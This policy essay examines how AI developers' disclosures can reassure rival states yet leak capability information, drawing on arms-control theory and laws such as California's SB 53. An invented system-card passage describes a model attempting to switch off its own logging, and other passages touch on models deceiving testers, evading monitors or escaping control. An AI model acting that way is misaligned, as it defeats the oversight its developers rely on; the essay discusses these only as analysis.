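# AI disclosures and rival states: reassurance against leaked capability information

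## How one disclosure can both calm a rival state and help it

An AI disclosure is any statement by an AI developer about what its systems can do, what risks they carry, how it guards against those risks, or what has gone wrong. Developers write most disclosures for customers, regulators and the public, but foreign governments read them too. Those governments care most about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, because these models can find flaws in software, speed up research and perhaps shift the military balance. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI.

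An AI disclosure can reassure a rival government by lowering its fear that another state will use AI against it, leave it far behind or lose control of a dangerous system. The same disclosure can help that government build a comparable system, steal one or choose which buildings to sabotage. The three main proposals for handling this problem are to give the detail only to regulators, to publish it, or to write disclosures that demonstrate safety but leave out methods. The choice among them depends on how far anyone can separate the reassuring facts from the ones that would help a rival.

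### What developers disclose

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, a public document in which a developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards, usually at the model's release. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) saw a security benefit in system cards because outsiders learn what the model can do without getting the research details they would need to rebuild it.

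A safety framework is a standing policy that applies across models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists levels of capability that would call for stronger protection, including AI that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months on its public models and some that run only inside the company. For each threat, the reports set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic may redact sensitive passages for reasons including export controls, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Outside reviewers may see more than the public does. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, draws on five passages missing from the public text of the February 2026 report in its *Updated Review of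 "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Incident reports, which describe failures, misuse and near misses, are a less settled practice. Shoker and colleagues recorded discussions in which participants could not say which model behaviours would count as an incident, or how to secure accurate reports while respecting intellectual property and users' privacy. Developers also submit confidential filings to regulators, some of them under disclosure laws such as California's SB 53.

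A foreign government has good reason to read whatever it can get about a model, because the developer has tested the model at length and the government usually has not. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a signed article in the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen wrote that they mark a point at which AI makes finding software flaws and developing malware markedly more efficient. His warning was based on what the models can do, and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

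### Three fears, and the facts that would answer them

One fear is of falling hopelessly behind. In the extreme case described by *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a state that expects a rival's AI to cancel out its nuclear deterrent will regard the rival's project as a threat to its survival, and may attack data centres or chip plants before the work is finished. Milder versions of this fear circulate outside government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who dreaded a future in which Anthropic alone controls the most advanced AI. He was speaking for himself, but it is easy to imagine government officials sharing his worry.

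Only information about the size of the gap can ease this fear, and that is capability information, such as test scores, tasks completed and the pace of improvement. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that its model Claude had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. That limit would give some reassurance to a government that suspected a runaway acceleration, but Anthropic could not have provided it without revealing how much its AI contributes to building more AI. If the gap really is large, an honest figure confirms the fear, a possibility that models of technology races treat in detail.

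A government may also fear that a foreign system will escape its makers' control and do damage across borders. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had raised this concern in China. Martin reported that a day after Chen's article, the Chinese internet regulator issued a framework that names loss of control as a core risk. The facts that would reassure a government are about behaviour and supervision, such as how often a model deceives its testers, what the developer monitors and how past incidents ended. Most of these facts reveal little about how strong the model is, but some reveal more. Anthropic expects early arguments that its models will not commit sabotage to rest heavily on the limits of what those models can do, so those arguments would also disclose information about capability.

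A state reading a disclosure may also fear that its rival will use AI against it, and this fear calls for different information. Officials in Beijing see models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons, according to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg story. They also asked why Anthropic refuses China access for ordinary purposes, so withholding access creates suspicion too. It would calm them to know who holds the model, which uses the developer forbids, and what the American government intends. A score on a hacking test doesn't provide that information, and a high score makes them more afraid. The nuclear scholar James Acton made a similar argument about nuclear powers in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* (2012), warning that more openness could in some circumstances set off an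 arms build-up.

### Four kinds of leak

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list the dangers of joint safety research between rival states. Such research may advance the whole field, give the rival a relative advantage, expose other secrets, or let someone plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. Publishing a document gives no one a chance to plant a backdoor, but it can create the other three dangers in four ways.

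The simplest kind of leaked capability information is the existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done. It can help a rival decide where to invest even if the developer gives no method. Know-how is the method itself, such as training techniques, data recipes and designs. Safety material can contain know-how, since some safety techniques also make models perform better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Giving a rival know-how is sometimes deliberate and harmless. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the early versions were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets.

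The other two routes concern theft and attack. Details of sites and equipment help a rival choose targets. Bucknall and colleagues note that an inspector in a data centre could learn which hardware is installed and where it is vulnerable, and a careless paragraph in a disclosure could reveal some of the same information. Spies can learn from a cue for espionage that something worth stealing exists, or who has it. The August 2026 risk report disclosed an unreleased model inside Anthropic. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) immediately speculated about whether the model was a specialised tool or too capable to release. An intelligence service can investigate the same question by other means. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, withheld one appendix entirely but included a public section on how the company protects its model weights, the learned numbers that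 let anyone who copies them run the model. That section may reassure a government that fears theft by terrorists, but it also gives a would-be thief a first idea of the defences.

An invented paragraph from a system card shows how closely all this can sit together:

> The model completed 14 of 20 simulated network intrusions without human help, up from 5 for our previous model. Most of the gain came from an extra stage of training on software-repair tasks that the model wrote for itself. In 9,000 monitored sessions, it tried to switch off its own logging three times, and our monitor stopped each attempt. Only vetted companies that defend networks have access, and we do not supply any armed forces. We are already using a stronger model for our own research at our Nevada site.

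| Phrase | What may reassure | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 intrusions, against 5 | Puts a figure on the lead, which helps if the reader feared worse | Existence proof: a model can do this unaided |
| Training on tasks the model wrote for itself | Nothing | Know-how |
| Three attempts to switch off logging, all stopped | The developer watches the system and catches misbehaviour | A little: the monitor covers logging |
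| Vetted defenders only, no armed force | Limits hostile use, if the reader believes it | Almost nothing, unless the card names the companies |
| A stronger model at the Nevada site | Nothing, and it makes the lead look larger | Cue for espionage and a possible target |

An editor could remove the training method and the Nevada site without making the disclosure any less reassuring. The sentences about logging and access provide most of the reassurance and reveal little that would help a rival, although signalling theory gives reasons to doubt that a rival would take the promise about armed forces at face value. The intrusion score is harder to handle because it shows a rival the size of the lead and proves that the feat is possible, while also adding to the rival's fear of attack. Replacing the score with "improved performance" would reduce both the leak and the reassurance.

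### The transparency-security trade-off

Political scientists know this problem from arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms races when a negotiated limit would leave both sides richer. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. Their explanation is that the information that shows a state is keeping its promise can also open it to attack or help its rival in an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

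Their model has two states, a builder that could arm and a watcher that would prefer it didn't. In each period, the watcher either takes a costly action, such as a strike, sabotage or an arms programme of its own, or offers to settle their dispute. The builder decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the builder is open to monitoring.

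Without a deal the builder arms, and the watcher either puts up with it or pays to respond. A deal would save those costs. Call the saving S; the watcher can use it to reward restraint. The builder will keep its word if the prospect of losing the reward outweighs the temptation to cheat:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here δ discounts the future, W is what the builder could expect from a conflict once armed, and P is what it gets when the watcher punishes it. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapon appears or because monitoring detects the effort to build it. Better monitoring raises the left side, so no promise is credible if τ is below some minimum, called the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies alone can meet this requirement, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

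If they do not, the builder has to open up, and then monitoring affects how a fight would go. Inspectors can recruit informants, find weak points and collect targets. Write A(τ) for what the watcher could expect from a conflict when the builder is open to degree τ, and R for what the builder could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed. The deal must also satisfy

1 + δA(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

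The right side is the total value the two states have to share over time, and the 1 on the left is the current period's value, already divided. If the states' alternatives to the deal add up to more than the total, no division can satisfy both. Since A(τ) grows as monitoring becomes more revealing, this condition sets a maximum for τ, and that maximum is the security requirement.

No level of monitoring works when the watcher needs more than the builder can safely allow. Suppose the watcher needs to catch 60 of every 100 attempts at cheating, but any inspection that catches more than 40 would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. At 50, the builder can still cheat and the watcher is already tempted to attack. If monitoring gave the watcher no advantage in a conflict, there would be no upper limit, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the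 temptation to cheat.

In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman find that with no deal in force, the builder stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would give the watcher an advantage in conflict. A refusal to disclose is therefore weak evidence that a state has something incriminating to hide.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that had concealed the programmes and also guarded his life. Meanwhile, the United States was encouraging coups, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

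Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and which any spy can count in dock. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Such an agreement would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little war material Britain had. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement of the Cold War possible, since each side could count the other's missiles from above. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspectors. American negotiators first proposed that they go anywhere at any time, then realised that the United States could not accept this on its own soil. The final arrangement gave inspectors much narrower access. It included a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing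 technical details of the others.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off mattered in some very large cases. It is harder to say how often it decides the outcome, because the researchers picked the settings themselves. The comparison with AI is also partial, since a system card doesn't verify a treaty. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring and warn that such reports may allow unintended inferences about what a state has left out, as happened with the unreleased model in Anthropic's risk report.

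### Whether the trade-off is milder for advanced AI

In the model, the trade-off is worst when the capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, and when other secrets share the same site. Most AI seems to meet both conditions. Katzke and Futerman accept this and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they make an exception for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see and which should be easy to distinguish from civilian work. No economy or army depends on superintelligence yet, because nobody has built it. A state could protect other secrets by keeping its training computers apart from those that run military AI. They also argue that the danger is so great that states would tolerate some leakage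 to avert it.

The last step depends on a claim about payoffs. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine, so even quite leaky or imperfect monitoring would be enough. But the result is sensitive to the value of racing alone. A government that puts it at 9 needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will hold back, and one that puts it above 10 will race whatever it learns. The people Katzke and Futerman are answering believe that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the winner would probably face war or lose control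 of its AI. The trade-off is therefore mild only if governments agree with them.

Verification specialists are less confident about the practical side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states might hide or disperse data centres, and that finding a data centre is a long way from knowing what runs in it. Learning that requires going inside, where AI firms keep model weights, algorithms and users' data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favours a ban but concedes that states may struggle to detect secret projects inside military facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for governments that might spend billions of dollars to defeat the monitors. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or methods that need far less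 computing, would weaken their case.

Their argument seems sound for one narrow purpose, spotting a giant construction project from outside. It helps little with present disclosures, which concern general-purpose models that companies sell to the public and use in their own research. Katzke and Futerman expect control to fail for this kind of AI.

### Company documents and state declarations

States that cannot agree on limits have often settled for confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misjudgement between states without limiting their forces, for example through notification or exchange of information. Cold War examples include hotlines, notice of troop movements and invitations to observe military exercises. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) also distinguish arms control, which works through agreed limits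 and reductions, from confidence-building, which works through transparency and cooperation. They suggest that AI may not be ready for arms control. Shoker and colleagues count system cards and incident sharing among the confidence-building measures available for AI.

A company's document still differs from a state's declaration. A government that notifies a rival of an exercise speaks for the forces involved, can ask for the same notice in return, and can be held responsible if it lies. As Fujimoto and Benz observe, governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give national interests less weight. Anthropic can describe its safeguards, but it cannot promise what the American armed forces will do, and its safety framework is a voluntary policy that it reserves the right to revise. It also chooses what to publish for commercial reasons, such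 as winning customers. The builder in Coe and Vaynman's model is a single actor that weighs each revelation against its own security, whereas in AI a firm makes the disclosure and a state bears the consequences.

System cards are also hard to verify. Shoker and colleagues note that cards often describe a model as it was before the final safety training, which outsiders cannot obtain, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what such a model can do. A system card is therefore best suited to easing fears about loss of control, because the developer knows the most about that risk and the facts that reassure a rival help it least. A card can also indicate the size of a lead, but doing so reveals capability. A company has little standing to reassure anybody about whether one state will turn its AI against another.

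## The case for giving the detail only to regulators

A developer that posts a system card on its website cannot choose who reads it. A hospital considering buying the model and a foreign intelligence officer studying it can download the same file. Some people conclude that developers should send the sensitive detail to a regulator, whose staff can be legally bound to secrecy, and publish only a summary. The regulator could then act on the intrusion score in the invented system card without a rival seeing it.

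A regulator can also demand more than a company would publish. Companies leave out of public documents whatever might embarrass them or help a competitor, and readers cannot make them answer follow-up questions. A regulator can choose the questions, repeat them every quarter and fine a company that lies. These powers matter most for models that run only inside a company, because customers never test them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's plan for federal law, points out that the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is in these internal systems, and that developers have an incentive to keep it there.

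Companies may also be franker when competitors and foreign governments will not see what they disclose. If a safety team finds that its monitor misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, publishing the finding would show attackers what to exploit, but reporting it to a regulator would not. The team's candour will still depend on what the regulator does with the report. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in June 2026 the American government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before their release. After that, a company may hesitate to tell the government how alarming its next model is. Americans for Responsible Innovation would bar the government from penalising truthful disclosures and would protect companies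 that correct their own errors in good faith. But its plan would also let senior officials halt a dangerous model, subject to quick court review, so an honest disclosure could still do a company serious harm.

### Treating research methods as secrets

A stricter version of this view would stop research methods from circulating at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He called the laboratories' unpublished algorithmic ideas the United States' most important defence secrets, and argued that companies could not keep them from China without the government's help.

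In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wants to hold back research, but so that governments keep the option of stopping AI development. They have that option as long as training a dangerous model takes a huge computing cluster, which inspectors can find and watch. Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and the estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the low figure, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years. At the high figure, it would take 1/3,600 of that, and before long there might be no large cluster to watch. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse and would restrict research that raises general capabilities.

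The two proposals conflict in practice. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy so that the United States stays ahead, while Barnett wants restrictions that bind every country and that rivals can check. Barnett warns that states unwilling to open military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes. Even if no such programme exists, rivals would need to confirm its absence. A government that classifies more of its AI research will find it harder to prove restraint later.

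Leaving methods out of company disclosures reduces reassurance only slightly. Classifying whole areas of research would do more harm, because safety researchers outside the secret programme would lose access to any safety technique that also makes models stronger.

### How California divides the information

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) already separates what companies must tell the public from what they must tell the state. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's summary, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The fullest duties apply to companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

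Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses in-house. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

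If the developer in the invented system card were large enough for all these duties to apply, the law would divide the facts in the card as follows.

| Fact in the card | What the public must get | What only the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 intrusions completed | A summary of the risk assessment and its result, possibly without the score | Nothing more |
| Training on tasks the model wrote for itself | Nothing | Nothing |
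| Three attempts to switch off logging | A summary, if the attempts formed part of a risk assessment | An incident report, if the model used deception and the attempts showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Access for vetted defenders only | The general restrictions on use | Nothing more |
| A stronger model for in-house research | The company's general policy on internal use | A regular summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment |
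| The Nevada site | Nothing | Nothing |

The company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, it could remove from the risk assessment the name of the industrial control system that the model broke into most easily, on grounds of public safety. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The description can leave out detail, because the law requires it only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The company decides what to redact without needing prior approval.

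The stronger in-house model needs no transparency report, because the company has not released it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends a summary of any assessment of its catastrophic risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. If the model deceived the company and escaped its monitoring in a way the law defines as a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to tell the office. If there were an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to warn whichever authority could deal with it.

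California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a Californian agency's documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and reports from employees, so the office can refuse a request about the in-house model from a journalist or a foreign consulate. The Legislature said that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office or the attorney general may still pass incident reports to the governor, legislators or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. Few companies are large enough to have the full set of duties, so a well-informed reader may still guess who was involved.

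SB 53 relies heavily on confidential filing but requires companies to disclose little in confidence. The filings on internal use are summaries, and no company has to explain its training methods to anyone. Theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the law would not otherwise require a company to tell the state that foreign spies had copied its weights. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so neither the public reports nor the confidential ones need to address a rival's fear that the American military will use the model against it.

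### New York, Brussels and Congress

New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical public frameworks and transparency reports. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It exempts these reports from the state's freedom of information law, even after the office sends them to another agency. The office's own annual reports start in 2028.

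The European Union gives its regulator a larger share of the detail. Companies can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The code calls for public summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code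 of Practice* (2025).

American developers that follow the code therefore give unpublished risk information to a foreign, though friendly, regulator. Anyone who wants confidential filing to protect a national lead has to decide whether to trust the EU with that information.

Congress has not displaced the state laws. In September, Merken and Scarcella's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) found that no single federal law was aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 November, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) still described a choice between a coalition that wants to restrain the technology companies and one that wants to speed up adoption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises a June draft that would require frontier developers to disclose information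 and undergo a form of outside audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict.

Federal law could also make more information public. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) describes a bill that would have companies tell both consumers and the Federal Trade Commission about their training data sources and training mechanisms. If the commission asked for enough detail, companies could come close to publishing their know-how.

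### The framework that the White House has not published

The federal government has meanwhile built a confidential channel without a statute. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. On 4 August White House staff went over the completed framework with companies including, according to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the staff told the companies the government would not publish the framework.

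Only parts of this arrangement are classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold for government review. Developers learn the threshold when officials think it appropriate. The White House is withholding the framework itself, although it is unclassified. The framework is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property that apply while the government has a model. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the government has promised to protect what it receives, although the whole case for confidential review depends on that.

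Classifying the tests makes sense because a list of the exact tasks would show a rival which attacks worry Washington and let a developer train its model to pass them. The reason for withholding the procedures is less clear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology. Semafor reported worries in the industry that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the "trusted partners" who get early access might include foreign governments.

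Pressure to publish grew during the autumn. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported a letter from more than two dozen organisations across the political spectrum, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit by Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. The order expressly denies creating any licence. But as Mondaq noted, a company that stays out risks its reputation and closer attention from national security officials, so taking part may be close to compulsory. If it is, the government will get to use the model itself, which is worth more than anything in California's files.

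### A proposal for reporting automated research

In late October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower plan that would require major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to build new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). The aim was to give federal officials a better view of a process that may be accelerating. The proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

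The group's August blueprint had set out a detailed version, borrowing from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter if they have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file again within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. Each filing would also report how many of the AI's outputs a person had examined, and whether people could step in before those outputs entered later research.

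Nearly all of this would stay confidential, and trade secrets and proprietary information would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The public would get summaries of only one category, covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which the blueprint describes as less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the others. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' figures.

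Suppose AI agents working alone use 60% of a company's computing for research on stronger models and 20% of its computing for safety research. The public summary would cover the safety work, so a rival would learn something about how the company automates its checks but nothing about how fast its models might improve, which is what a government afraid of falling behind wants to know. The annual report could give part of the answer without identifying any one laboratory. However, an average over a handful of companies could hide one that was pulling far ahead, and rivals would know that.

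### Objections and replies

A confidential filing cannot reassure a government that never reads it. Chinese officials can learn from SB 53 that companies file regular risk summaries, but they have to guess what the summaries contain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, secrecy is weak evidence of guilt, but governments may still assume the worst, as American leaders did about Iraq. Supporters of confidential filing can reply that the laws still make some information public, and that a regulator can announce its conclusions without releasing the evidence, for instance that no unreleased model has passed a given threshold. How much such an announcement reassures a foreign government depends on whether it trusts the official who makes it.

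A classified review can also look like a weapons programme. The American framework is more open to this suspicion than California's law, because the government gets a powerful model weeks before the public and secretly tests how well it hacks. From Beijing, such a test would be hard to distinguish from an effort to collect flaws in Chinese networks. Barnett's point about classified research applies here too, since the suspicion can arise even if no weapons programme exists. Publishing the rules would help and do little harm, though a rival might doubt them. The government has given rivals no such assurance so far, but it could name the agency that runs the tests, state how long the agency keeps a model and forbid it to use the model for anything else, without revealing any of the tests.

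A regulator that collects every developer's secrets also gives spies an attractive target. One answer is to give the regulator less detail. California collects summaries, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave the detailed records with the companies and send in examiners when a filing looked wrong. This loses some of the benefit of disclosing to regulators, because the regulator knows less than it could have demanded. It also leaves the evidence with companies that spies already target. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls for intelligence agencies to do more to counter threats against American AI companies.

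The last common objection is that outside experts cannot correct mistakes in documents they never see. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees merit in this objection, though it favours confidential filing. Its *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* draws a comparison with banking, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation. The group would therefore keep companies' research figures confidential but publish the standards the government uses to judge them.

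Supporters of confidential filing also propose giving selected outside experts access to the confidential detail. Under the August blueprint, the government could accredit private verifiers to examine developers on its behalf. Companies sometimes allow such access voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it let METR see passages missing from its public risk report. The regulator still needs staff who can recognise a bad test. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The outside experts would also need protection if they found a serious error and nobody acted on it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

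## The case for publishing the detail

People who favour publication object to confidential filing mainly because foreign governments cannot read the documents, even if a few outside experts can. If a company publishes its evidence, Chinese officials can give it to their own scientists, who can look for flaws in the argument and repeat the tests on their own models.

A larger readership should also catch more mistakes. The invented system card describes training on tasks that the model wrote for itself, and the three attempts to switch off logging. An outside researcher who read both might ask whether the model had written tasks that were easier to pass with the logs off, and could test the idea on a smaller model. A regulator's staff might also think of this, but there are few of them, and SB 53 would not give them the training details.

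The most ambitious argument is that secrecy gives developers a reason to race. A company that can keep a better training method to itself gains a lot by finding it first. If it had to publish the method at once, its competitors would have it too, and the discovery would be worth much less.

In an early analysis of these questions in 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered different kinds of openness separately. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good in the long run. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities worried him more, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became dangerous. A developer can spend six months on safety and still finish first if it has a year's lead, but not if it has only a month's. Later proposals for publication try to avoid this problem by putting the race under joint control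 or by publishing only the safety work.

### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released Plan A, a detailed story about how the United States and China could regulate frontier AI together. Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes on a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, write that the plan aims to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Lawfare, introducing another interview with him, describes the story form as a way to test a policy by working out how it might go in practice.

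The plan relies on what Kokotajlo's team calls total research transparency. Each country would see nearly all of the other's AI research, and so would everybody else. If one side disliked something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

Companies would run finished, approved models in one kind of data centre and do all their research and training in another. American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its work in the research centres. The logs would go into two databases. One would be sealed and hold the model weights, the numbers that a model computes as it works, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it directly. The other would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out. Anyone in the world could request material from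 the second database, or buy computing time in the centre and run experiments on a half-trained model. A public record would show everything that went in or out.

The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, roughly the text of a long novel. Users would bid for shares of the allowance, and the public would get a free copy of whatever they took out. This protects the weights, which fill enormous files, while still letting out ideas, which take up little space. The limit would slow a thief but might not stop one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which someone using the whole allowance could send in 23 days. Much of the protection must therefore come from the public record, since other users would notice a buyer who used the whole allowance for three weeks. A patient thief might still hide the weights in harmless-looking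 files.

Kokotajlo's team compared this arrangement with three others.

| Option | Who sees the research | New frontier models? | How well the public can debate safety | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Yes | Very well | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; outsiders get reports that both governments have approved | Yes | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
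| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Yes | Hardly at all | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | There are no new models to debate | None, because there is no new progress |

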